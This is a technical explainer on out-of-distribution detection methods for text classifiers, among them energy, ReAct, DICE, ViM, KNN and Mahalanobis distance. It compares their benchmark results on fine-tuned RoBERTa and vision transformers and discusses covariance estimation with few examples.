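This can help when there are many classes. If a classifier often splits its probability between politics and business but never between politics and cooking, a text split between politics and cooking fits no template. With two classes there is no such pattern, and a more confident prediction can count as less familiar, which is the opposite of MSP. For example, if the template for positive reviews is 0.98 positive and 0.02 negative, a review with a positive probability of 0.9997 has a divergence of 0.0186, while one with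 0.95 has a divergence of only 0.0163.

GradNorm is based on gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would change some quantity. Here the quantity is the divergence between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution over the $C$ classes. For a linear output layer, the gradient for the weight from activation $h_i$ to class $j$ is $h_i(p_j - 1/C)$. Adding up the absolute values gives a product of two sums:

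$$d_{\text{GradNorm}}(x) = -\Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_j \big|p_j - \tfrac{1}{C}\big|\Big)$$

The first factor is the size of the hidden vector. The second is how far the probabilities are from uniform, which is another measure of confidence.

### ReAct and DICE

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, looked at the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. On familiar photographs, the average activation was about the same for every unit. On unfamiliar ones, some units had much higher averages, and these high activations can inflate the logits. ReAct limits every activation to a maximum $c$ and recomputes the logits:

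$$\bar h_i = \min(h_i, c)$$

Suppose an OOD image has activations of 0.5, 0.8 and 6.0, and each has a weight of 1 in a class's logit, so the logit is 7.3. Clipping at $c = 1$ reduces the 6.0 to 1.0 and the logit to 2.3. A familiar image with activations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 keeps its logit of 2.6, which is now higher than the OOD image's.

The detector then applies the energy score to the new logits. On ResNet-50, this raised the average AUROC over four sets of OOD images from 0.862 to 0.930. Classification accuracy dropped from 75.1% to 73.8%, but classifying accepted images with the original activations avoids this loss. Sun and colleagues set $c$ at the 90th percentile of the in-domain activations, which was 1.00. At the 65th percentile, the AUROC was 0.741, well below the 0.862 without clipping.

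DICE removes weights instead of limiting activations. It estimates how much each weight contributes to its class's logit on average over the in-domain data, and keeps only the weights with the largest contributions:

$$v_{ik} = \mathbb{E}[w_{ik} h_i], \qquad z'_k = \sum_i m_{ik}\, w_{ik} h_i$$

Here $m_{ik}$ is 1 if $v_{ik}$ is among the largest values and 0 otherwise. The aim is to remove weights that mostly add noise to the logits. DICE also computes the energy score as its last step.

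### ViM and nearest neighbours

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, uses the part of the hidden vector that is unusual for in-domain data. In-domain vectors vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. ViM finds the directions of greatest variation and takes whatever part $r(x)$ of a new vector lies outside them. It multiplies the length of this residual by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that the result is on the same scale as a typical top logit, and treats it as the logit of an additional class:

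$$d_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert}}{\sum_k e^{z_k} + e^{\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert}}$$

MSP cannot distinguish two texts that both have logits of 4 and 0. If the virtual logit is 1 for the first text and 5 for the second, their ViM scores are 0.05 and 0.73.

The k-nearest-neighbour score (KNN) ignores the logits. It is the distance from the new text's vector to the $k$-th closest vector in the in-domain data:

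$$d_{\text{KNN}}(x) = \lVert h(x) - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

KNN makes no assumption about the shape of the in-domain data, which may form several separate clusters. It needs stored examples, though. The 66,223 training headlines for Baran and colleagues' news classifier take up about 200 megabytes when stored as 768 numbers each. KNN also works on models without fine-tuning because it does not need a classification head.

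### News headlines against other texts

For the first group of tests, Baran and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on HuffPost news headlines, which average ten words. They used the seven most common classes as in-domain data and ten others as near-OOD inputs. They also tested tweets, three sets of reviews, and texts in nine other languages that use the Latin alphabet. All results are averages over five training runs.

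| AUROC | Held-out news classes | Tweets | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.742 | 0.748 | 0.842 | 0.966 | 0.953 | 0.951 |
| Energy | 0.776 | 0.848 | 0.926 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| ReAct | 0.775 | 0.845 | 0.924 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| GradNorm | 0.772 | 0.818 | 0.908 | 0.990 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| KL-matching | 0.629 | 0.540 | 0.677 | 0.925 | 0.889 | 0.867 |
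| DICE | 0.582 | 0.609 | 0.609 | 0.766 | 0.844 | 0.693 |
| KNN | 0.801 | 0.929 | 0.964 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| ViM | 0.799 | 0.892 | 0.960 | 0.906 | 0.929 | 0.981 |

KNN had the highest AUROC in every column. Its lead was largest on the tweets, where its FPR95 was 34.4%, compared with 77.3% for MSP and 55.7% for energy. Text in other languages was easy to detect, and KNN accepted only 1.4% of it as in-domain.

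The held-out news classes were much harder to detect. ViM had the lowest FPR95 on them, but it still accepted 71.5% of the unfamiliar headlines as in-domain.

ViM did well on SST-2's short sentences but worse than plain MSP on the much longer IMDB and Yelp reviews. Its FPR95 on IMDB was 86.5%, even though its AUROC was 0.906. Baran and colleagues suspect that ViM has trouble with long texts after training on short ones. The energy score, which uses the same logits, had an AUROC of 0.996 on these reviews, so adding the residual must have made detection worse. This could happen if the residual is smaller for long texts than for headlines, but nobody measured it.

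Part of MSP's disadvantage may come from how the test counts errors. The classifier mislabelled 17.6% of in-domain headlines. A low MSP on one of these is useful in practice, but an OOD test counts it as a false alarm. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this can matter for images. On ResNet-50, MSP's FPR95 was 27.5 points worse than GradNorm's when all test images of known classes counted as in-domain, but 16.6 points better when only the correctly classified ones did. Counting only correctly classified headlines as in-domain might narrow the gaps in the news table, although KNN's large lead on the tweets would be hard to explain this way.

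### Semantic and background shift

For semantic shift, Baran and colleagues divided 20 Newsgroups into computing, politics and sports. They trained on each group in turn and used each of the other two as OOD inputs, which gives six pairs. For background shift, they made six pairs in the same way from IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp reviews. All figures below are AUROC. The first two columns show the average over the six pairs for each kind of shift, and the others show one example of each kind.

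| AUROC | Semantic, average | Background, average | Computing vs politics | IMDB vs Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.915 | 0.760 |
| Energy | 0.957 | 0.813 | 0.963 | 0.749 |
| ReAct | 0.956 | 0.817 | 0.962 | 0.753 |
| GradNorm | 0.952 | 0.722 | 0.955 | 0.662 |
| KL-matching | 0.782 | 0.497 | 0.780 | 0.320 |
| DICE | 0.533 | 0.478 | 0.346 | 0.496 |
| KNN | 0.966 | 0.923 | 0.970 | 0.975 |
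| ViM | 0.981 | 0.912 | 0.986 | 0.984 |

Energy and GradNorm improve on MSP only for semantic shift. This fits the earlier argument that a good classifier's confidence contains no information about style or source. Changing the formula applied to the logits cannot add that information. KNN and ViM can find it in directions of the hidden vector that the head ignores. The difference is large for a model trained on IMDB, where the energy score had an FPR95 of 92.8% on Yelp reviews, compared with 15.1% for KNN and 8.2% for ViM.

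Image classifiers provide more direct evidence that the discarded directions are useful. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) removes the part of the hidden vector that points along the predicted class's weights, then compares the direction of the remainder with the average direction for that class. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this comparison beat the energy score for all three networks tested. On ViT, a transformer that processes patches of an image much as BERT processes tokens, its AUROC was 0.823, against 0.793 for the energy score. Adding the two scores gave 0.843.

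Even the best methods were weak when SST-2 was the in-domain data. KNN had an AUROC of 0.872 on IMDB reviews but accepted 88.3% of them as in-domain at the 95% threshold. IMDB's reviews average more than 200 words and SST-2's sentences fewer than ten, but this difference did not make the reviews easy to detect.

The results for KL-matching fit the two-class example above. On IMDB vs Yelp, its AUROC is 0.320, far below MSP's 0.760, but both methods have an FPR95 of 92.3%. Both rank texts with a low top probability as the least familiar, and these texts determine the 95% threshold. Among texts classified with high confidence, KL-matching may rank an in-domain review as less familiar than a Yelp review with a slightly lower top probability, which reduces AUROC but leaves FPR95 unchanged. Baran and colleagues do not discuss this, but the two methods' FPR95 figures also differ by no more than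 0.3 points for the other five background pairs.

### Headlines made of shuffled words

Baran and colleagues also built nonsense headlines of the same lengths as the originals by drawing words at random from all the headlines in a category. This changes the text more than reordering one headline does, because the words had mostly never appeared together.

The detectors largely missed nonsense made from the seven in-domain classes. The AUROC was 0.590 for MSP, 0.607 for ViM and 0.676 for KNN. KNN still accepted 85.7% of these texts at the 95% threshold. Nonsense made from the ten held-out classes was easier to detect than the real headlines from those classes, with KNN reaching an AUROC of 0.887 on the nonsense and 0.801 on the headlines.

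Baran and colleagues conclude that language models still tend to behave like a bag of words in text classification. That describes this classifier reasonably well, but the test is weak evidence about what RoBERTa can represent. Fine-tuning trained the model to recognise topics, and a random selection of words from political headlines still has an obvious topic. The last layer may have dropped word-order information that earlier layers contain. Baran and colleagues did not test a score based on how probable the text is, such as GPT-2's perplexity. Such a score would probably do better on this test, because a random word is usually an unlikely continuation of the words before it.

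### Why ReAct and DICE didn't help

In all 20 tests, ReAct's AUROC was within 0.007 of the energy score's, whereas on ResNet-50 it had gained 0.068 on average. DICE was worse than MSP in every test, and its results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.132 for the model trained on computing and tested on politics.

One possible reason is the kind of activation these methods were designed for. In ResNet-50, as in Kim's text network, an operation called ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The resulting activations are never negative and many are small, so a high value stands out. RoBERTa's layers end with layer normalisation instead. For each token, it subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the 768 values and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. It then applies a learned scale and shift, the same for every text:

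$$h_i = \gamma_i \frac{a_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta_i$$

Without the learned scale and shift, the values 0.5, 0.8 and 6.0 become −0.77, −0.65 and 1.41. The vector can no longer be large overall, and some of its values are negative. A vector of 768 numbers can still contain a single extreme value, but that value may be positive or negative.

ReAct only limits large positive activations. Suppose the activations are 0.5, 0.8 and −6.0, with weights of 1, 1 and −1. The logit is 7.3, the same as in the earlier example, but clipping at 1 doesn't change it because −6.0 is already below the limit.

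Signed activations may cause a different problem for DICE. If an activation is +2 for half of the in-domain texts and −2 for the other half, its average contribution to a logit is zero, so DICE would discard the weight even though it changes the logit substantially for every text. After a ReLU, activations can't be negative, so a weight that often matters has a clearly positive or negative average contribution.

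These explanations are inferences, since Baran and colleagues did not examine RoBERTa's activations. Yang and colleagues plotted activations for image networks. In the convolutional network, OOD images caused isolated spikes above ReAct's limit. In ViT, the activations were symmetric and showed no clear difference between in-domain and OOD images.

Another possible cause is the settings, which Baran and colleagues took from the original papers. They acknowledge that this may have affected the results. They had to fit ReAct's limit to RoBERTa's own activations, but the percentile came from image experiments. The share of weights that DICE removes also came from networks with different hidden layers. Better settings might reduce the damage, but the benchmark can't show whether the settings or the methods themselves caused it.

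### The same methods on vision transformers

Vision transformers also use layer normalisation, so they offer a partial test of the first explanation. Zhao, Xu and colleagues compared several methods on convolutional networks and transformers in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). One was ASH, which *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced for images. ASH removes a large portion of an input's activations and lightly adjusts the rest. The ASH-S variant keeps the highest activations, sets the others to zero and rescales the result.

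The table gives average AUROC over eight sets of OOD images. Swin is another vision transformer, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes.

| Network and in-domain data | MSP | Energy | ReAct | DICE | ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.763 | 0.810 | 0.865 | 0.836 | 0.903 |
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.769 | 0.713 | 0.185 |
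| Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.773 | 0.601 | 0.801 | 0.501 | 0.193 |
| ViT-B-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 0.973 | 0.924 | 0.911 |
| ViT-B-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.852 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.421 | 0.843 |

ReAct clearly improves on the energy score for both transformers on ImageNet, so layer normalisation alone can't explain why ReAct did nothing for RoBERTa. But the energy score was worse than MSP on these two networks, and on ViT, ReAct's clipping only raised it to about MSP's level. On RoBERTa's news tests, the energy score already beat MSP, so clipping may have had less room to improve it.

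The ViT models for CIFAR are a closer parallel to RoBERTa, because they are also pretrained transformers fine-tuned on a smaller task. ReAct again leaves the AUROC almost unchanged, and DICE again lowers it, drastically on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning may therefore matter as much as the type of activation, though these experiments don't isolate the effect of either.

ASH fails more clearly, with AUROCs far below chance for both transformers on ImageNet. In 2026, Yang and colleagues found a similarly low AUROC of 0.368 on ViT, which they attribute to ASH's assumption that activations are sparse. After a ReLU, the lowest values are at or near zero, so removing them discards little information. In a layer-normalised vector, the lowest values are large negative numbers that may contain as much information as the positive ones.

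The results for VRA-P, another method in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, support this explanation. VRA-P limits high activations as ReAct does, but also sets low ones to zero. It beat ReAct on ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 0.886 against 0.865, but fell to 0.357 on ViT, where ReAct had 0.769. The two methods also use different thresholds, which could explain part of the difference, but removing the low activations is the most likely cause of the drop. ASH would probably fail on RoBERTa for the same reason, but none of these studies applies it to text.

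ReAct can also fail on convolutional networks. *ViM* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.902 for ReAct on Swin but only 0.491 on RepVGG, a convolutional network. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), ReAct increased the average error of all nine scores it was combined with on two types of convolutional network, although it helped in some individual settings. Zhu and colleagues tested 45 image classifiers and concluded that the choice of model should count as part of the detection method. That seems right for text too, which limits how far one can generalise from a benchmark that uses only RoBERTa Base.

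The methods that did best on RoBERTa also have mixed results on vision transformers. *ViM* found that ViM and Mahalanobis distance were the two best methods on ViT. In Yang and colleagues' tests, ViM's AUROC was 0.896 on Swin but 0.774 on ViT, slightly below the energy score. KNN scored 0.448 on ViT with about 13 reference images per class, but 0.778 with all of ImageNet's training images. Baran and colleagues' news classifier had thousands of reference headlines per class on average, which may partly explain KNN's good results. A chatbot with a hundred examples per class would be closer to the case with 13 images per class.

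### Choosing settings without OOD examples

Some detectors have settings that need tuning, such as the limit in ReAct or the number of neighbours in KNN. Benchmarks often tune these on a separate set of OOD examples, but real deployments rarely have a representative set. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that even the ranking of detectors can depend on the tuning set.

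Sun and colleagues used images of random noise to choose ReAct's percentile. Mondal and colleagues propose a substitute that needs only in-domain data. They leave out some of the known classes, train a new classifier on the rest, and treat the omitted classes as OOD. They repeat this with different randomly chosen classes left out and select the detector settings with the best average result. They then apply these settings to the original classifier, which was trained on all the known classes.

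On CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, ReAct's AUROC was 0.698 after tuning on noise and 0.782 after tuning on omitted classes. Tuning on in-domain images slightly altered to raise the classifier's error gave 0.751. But with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, tuning on noise gave ReAct its best result on four of five OOD sets. The omitted classes helped more consistently with detectors that have several settings, since these detectors can overfit to an artificial tuning set. One with seven settings had an AUROC of 0.518 on handwritten digits after tuning on noise and 0.787 after tuning on omitted classes.

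Mondal and colleagues tested only convolutional image classifiers and left transformers to future work, partly because of the computation required. They trained 50 additional networks for CIFAR-10. Baran and colleagues needed 222 hours on one mid-range graphics card to train 35 RoBERTa models, so 50 more would take roughly 300 hours at the same rate. Many companies could afford that, and fewer models might be enough. The method also requires more than two classes. It could work for the seven-class news classifier, but leaving out one class of a two-class sentiment classifier would leave nothing to distinguish.

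Zhao and colleagues avoid the search for settings by deriving the adjustment from the in-domain activations. They divide the range of activation values into 100 intervals and calculate how much the activations in each interval contribute to the top logit, on average over the training data. If $I$ is the list of these 100 contributions for one input, the multipliers for the intervals are

$$\theta^* = \frac{\sqrt{100}}{\lVert \mathbb{E}[I] \rVert}\,\mathbb{E}[I]$$

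Values that usually support the predicted class get a large multiplier, and values that usually count against it get a negative multiplier. Because the multipliers depend on the network's own activations, the method doesn't assume that negative values are unimportant. With the top logit as the score, it reached an AUROC of 0.826 on ViT-B-16 for ImageNet, compared with 0.769 for ReAct and 0.774 for MSP. On CIFAR, it did no better on average than the plain energy score. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives another adjustment of this kind, which had the lowest false positive rate among the compared methods on two sizes of ViT.

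Either adjustment would be easy to try on a fine-tuned RoBERTa, since both change only the last hidden layer. They seem unlikely to improve detection of background shift, because the adjusted activations still pass through the same classification head. KNN and ViM already avoid that limitation for the review classifiers without any adjustment.

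## Mahalanobis distance in a convolutional network and in RoBERTa

Like KNN and ViM, Mahalanobis distance uses the position of a text's hidden vector. It measures how far the vector is from the centre of the nearest in-domain class. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the detector for image classifiers. In 2021, Podolskiy and colleagues applied it to a convolutional text network and to fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa. With RoBERTa, it beat MSP on every dataset they tried, but with the convolutional network it did worse than MSP on one of them.

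### One Gaussian per class

Lee and colleagues assume that the last-layer vectors $h$ of each class $c$ follow a Gaussian distribution. Each class has its own centre $\mu_c$, but all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. With $D$ dimensions (768 for RoBERTa Base), the density of class $c$ at $h$ is

$$p(h \mid c) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^D |\Sigma|}} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)\right)$$

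Only the expression in the exponent differs between classes. It contains the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the OOD score is the smallest such distance to any class centre:

$$d_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose a class in two dimensions is centred on the origin, with a variance of 4 along the first axis, 0.01 along the second and no correlation. The point (2, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $2^2/4 = 1$. The point (0, 0.5) has one of $0.5^2/0.01 = 25$, although it is only a quarter as far from the centre in ordinary distance. In-domain points often lie 2 units away along the first axis, since that is one standard deviation, but 0.5 units along the second axis is five standard deviations.

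In practice, the centre $\mu_c$ is the average vector of the in-domain examples in class $c$. The shared covariance comes from the deviations of all $N$ examples from their own class centres:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

For the bank's chatbot, the detector would store 15 centres and one 768 × 768 matrix, or about 600,000 numbers, however many messages the bank collects. Sharing one matrix across the classes also requires less data. The matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and a hundred messages per class are too few to determine a separate matrix for each class.

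Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its connection to softmax. Suppose the assumption holds and class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ is proportional to $\pi_c\, p(h \mid c)$. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

$$h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h \;-\; 2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. What remains is a softmax over the logits

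$$z_c = \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c$$

These are weighted sums of the activations plus a constant, which is what a classification head computes. Softmax confidence lacks the cancelled term, so if a vector moves far out in a direction that favours no class, the probabilities stay the same but its distance from every centre grows.

If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, their probabilities have the softmax form, but a softmax classifier's hidden vectors can have other distributions. Lee and colleagues say only that the vectors "might" be Gaussian. To check this, they assigned images to the class with the nearest centre and got about the same accuracy as with softmax on three datasets.

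Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the shared covariance an unreasonable assumption. A classification head relies largely on a vector's direction, so each class's vectors tend to spread outward from the origin along a different line, which gives the classes different covariances.

The detector worked well anyway. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers (SVHN) as OOD inputs, Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.939 for the distance and 0.899 for MSP. ODIN, which combines temperature scaling with a small change to each image, reached 0.967. With a similar change to the images, the distance reached 0.983. Text models can't use this step directly, because tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly. Podolskiy and colleagues used the distance without it.

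### Requests to an assistant

Podolskiy and colleagues ran their tests on CLINC150 and two other datasets of requests to digital assistants. ROSTD has 12 classes, which they also merged into three, and its OOD texts are mostly subjective, vague or over-emotional remarks. SNIPS has seven classes and no OOD texts, so they repeatedly picked some classes at random as OOD and kept about 75% of the data as in-domain. The CNN started from GloVe word vectors. The table gives the average AUROC over ten runs.

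| In-domain data | CNN, MSP | CNN, Mahalanobis | RoBERTa, MSP | RoBERTa, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.941 | 0.952 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 0.952 | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| ROSTD, 3 classes | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.937 | 0.871 | 0.953 | 0.976 |

On CLINC150, the choice of network mattered more than the choice of score. Replacing the CNN with RoBERTa raised the AUROC by about 3 points with either score, while replacing MSP with Mahalanobis distance raised it by only a little over 1 point. With RoBERTa, the distance still reduced the share of OOD queries accepted at the 95% threshold from 12.5% to 7.3%. BERT Base with the distance had an AUROC of 0.973.

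The SNIPS result for the CNN is less certain than the averages suggest. With Mahalanobis distance, its AUROC fell by 6.6 points on average, but the AUROC's standard deviation between runs was 9.4 points, compared with 1.9 for RoBERTa. Results on SNIPS depend heavily on which classes are treated as OOD.

The distance also beat the previous best method for these tasks, a likelihood ratio between two recurrent language models. One model is trained on the in-domain text, and the other is trained on a copy corrupted with random noise so that it captures general background patterns. A text counts as unfamiliar if the in-domain model doesn't assign it a much higher probability than the background model does. The likelihood ratio reached 0.977 on the 12-class version of ROSTD, but only 0.914 on CLINC150 and 0.835 on SNIPS.

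Podolskiy and colleagues also found that larger models detected OOD queries better on CLINC150, with a smaller difference on ROSTD. Distilled models such as DistilBERT did about as well as the originals with Mahalanobis distance, but not with MSP. A company that needs a model small enough to run on a phone may therefore have more reason to use Mahalanobis distance.

### How RoBERTa arranges the classes

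To explain the difference between the networks, Podolskiy and colleagues measured the angles between class centres. In RoBERTa the centres were almost at right angles to each other. On CLINC150 their average cosine similarity was 0, with a standard deviation of 0.08, while the CNN's was 0.35.

This arrangement resembles neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. Kim and Yoon (2026) describe it for image models in *MahaVar*. The vectors of each class contract around their centre, and the centres spread out as evenly as possible. Relative to the overall mean, any two of the $C$ centres then have a cosine similarity of $-1/(C-1)$. This is almost zero for 150 classes but $-0.25$ for five, the number of known classes in a typical SNIPS split.

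| Dataset | Known classes | Full collapse | RoBERTa | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 150 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| ROSTD | 12 | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.24 |
| SNIPS | 5 | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0.15 |

RoBERTa's similarities follow the predicted trend, but only approximately, because Podolskiy and colleagues don't appear to have subtracted the overall mean. The CNN's values may be positive because the network replaces negative activations with zero, as Kim's network does, so no two of its vectors can have a negative cosine similarity.

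The angles can't explain why the distance works. Stretching or shifting all the vectors in the same way changes the angles between centres, but every Mahalanobis distance stays the same after one refits the centres and covariance. Tight clusters aren't enough to make the distance useful either. On SNIPS, the average cosine similarity between an in-domain text and its class centre was 0.99 for the CNN and 0.98 for RoBERTa, yet the distance helped only RoBERTa.

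A better explanation is that in-domain texts use only a small part of RoBERTa's vector space. CLINC150's 150 class centres span at most 149 directions around their mean. If every in-domain text lies near its class centre, the in-domain vectors hardly vary in the remaining directions. An OOD text can stand out in those remaining directions even if its position in the main ones looks ordinary.

The principal-component form of the distance makes this visible. Let $u_i$ be the directions of the covariance matrix, sorted from most to least variance, and $\lambda_i$ the variance along each. The score is then a sum with one term per direction:

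$$d_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad y_i = u_i^\top (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Podolskiy and colleagues plotted these terms for CLINC150. In fine-tuned RoBERTa, OOD queries had larger terms in the low-variance directions, after about the 150th, than in the earlier ones. This pattern did not appear for in-domain queries, in the CNN, or in RoBERTa before fine-tuning.

An OOD text can have a large Mahalanobis distance without looking unusual in any single direction. If the Gaussian model were exact, each term would average 1 for an in-domain text, and the sum over 768 directions would average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. An OOD text with terms 20% larger in the last 618 directions would score about 124 points higher, or three standard deviations.

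### Marginal and partial distance

Kamoi and Kobayashi found the same effect in image classifiers before Podolskiy and colleagues studied text, and they introduced two variants of the distance to test it. The marginal distance ignores the classes. It measures the distance from the mean $\mu$ of all in-domain vectors, using the covariance around that mean:

$$d_{\text{marg}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad y_i = u_i^\top (h(x)-\mu)$$

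The partial distance includes only some of the directions, for example those from the $k$-th onwards. For the marginal form, this is $\sum_{i=k}^{D} y_i^2/\lambda_i$. It resembles ViM's residual but divides each squared component by its variance.

On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a classifier that used only the first nine of 512 components was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all of them. With only the other 503, accuracy fell to 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. But those 503 components were enough for detecting SVHN images with the marginal distance, which had an AUROC of 0.939 both with them alone and with all 512. With only the first nine components, the class-based distance had an AUROC of 0.881, slightly below the 0.893 of ordinary Euclidean distance.

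Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the distance works mostly by using information that the classifier doesn't need, not for the reason Lee and colleagues gave. This also explains why a poor model of the classes does so little harm. If they are right, combining the distance with a confidence score should help. With CIFAR-100 as in-domain data, Tiny ImageNet as OOD data and settings tuned on other data, the AUROC was 0.682 for ODIN, 0.741 for the marginal distance and 0.863 for the two combined.

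With RoBERTa, Podolskiy and colleagues found little difference between the variants, all of which clearly beat Euclidean distance. The marginal and partial variants were more robust to a reduction in training data. Fitting the marginal detector requires no labels, although the fine-tuning before it does. Another variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the marginal distance from the class-based one.

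In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) drop the directions with the least variance, keeping enough to account for 95% or 99% of the total. They use pretrained image models without fine-tuning, and argue that many features of such a model are irrelevant to the new task and that dividing by their tiny variances only amplifies noise. Their method outperformed both the full Mahalanobis distance and Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kamoi and Kobayashi, whose first nine components explained only about 70% of the variance, so a 99% cutoff would keep many of the components they found useful.

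Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared image models and found no general rule for which directions are needed to detect OOD images. Some models came close to their best performance with only a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. One vision transformer did best with mainly low-variance directions. It therefore seems unsafe to assume that the pattern in fine-tuned RoBERTa holds for other text models.

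### Fewer examples than dimensions

The distance requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which doesn't exist when there are more dimensions than examples. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) explains that the covariance estimate also becomes unstable when the number of dimensions isn't small compared with the number of examples. The bank's 1,500 messages are enough to invert a 768 × 768 matrix, but they provide only about two examples per dimension.

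Suppose a class in two dimensions has two examples, at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The estimated variances are 4 and 0, so computing the score would require dividing by zero. A common workaround, the pseudoinverse, ignores any direction without variance. The point (0, 0.5) then scores 0, as if it lay at the centre. In a fine-tuned RoBERTa, the ignored directions may be the ones that reveal OOD texts.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested whether the covariance estimate was causing the errors. They fine-tuned RoBERTa Base on five examples for each of ROSTD's 12 classes. With a covariance estimated from those 60 examples, the distance had an AUROC of 0.850 and accepted 75.4% of OOD texts at the 95% threshold. When they kept the same network but estimated the covariance from all 30,000 training examples,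 the AUROC rose to 0.989 and the share of accepted OOD texts fell to 4.9%. Most of the AUROC gain came with the first 400 examples. Fine-tuning on 60 examples had therefore produced useful vectors, and the poor covariance estimate caused most of the errors.

A company with only 60 labelled examples can't use this solution unless it has other in-domain text. Shrinkage needs no additional data. It mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$, which has the same variance in every direction:

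$$\Sigma_{\text{shrink}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{D}\, I$$

The fraction $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/D$ is the average variance, which is 2 in the two-point example. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the variances of 4 and 0 become 3.8 and 0.2, so the point (0, 0.5) scores 1.25 and (2, 0) scores 1.05. This restores the right order, but the scores are much closer together than the 25 and 1 that the true variances of 4 and 0.01 would give.

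Talur and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ throughout. The Ledoit–Wolf method, which calculates $\alpha$ from the data, gave almost the same results. So did a simpler method that keeps each activation's variance and ignores all correlations. The table shows AUROC with five examples per class, averaged over 20 randomly drawn training sets.

| In-domain data | Examples | Mahalanobis, uncorrected | Mahalanobis, shrinkage | Energy | MSP |
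|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 classes | 15 | 0.714 | 0.949 | 0.934 | 0.930 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.902 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 60 | 0.851 | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.921 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.950 | 0.941 |

Shrinkage recovers most of the lost performance, but the corrected distance beats the energy score, which needs no covariance, by at most 1.5 points, while results on the three smaller training sets typically varied by about 3 points or more between draws. On CLINC150 with ten examples per class (1,500 in total), shrinkage no longer made a difference.

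Adding classes provides more examples for estimating the covariance, but it also makes detection harder because an OOD query is more likely to land near one of the class centres. Talur and colleagues trained on subsets of CLINC150 and measured how far OOD queries lay from the nearest class centre. Going from 3 to 20 classes reduced this distance by 20%, and using all 150 reduced it by 37%.

### Normalising the vectors

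Even with plenty of data, the Gaussian model can fit badly because of differences in vector length. Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that vectors drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian all have nearly the same length. In several image models, the lengths varied much more, both within and between classes. OOD scores tended to rise with vector length, whether or not the image was familiar.

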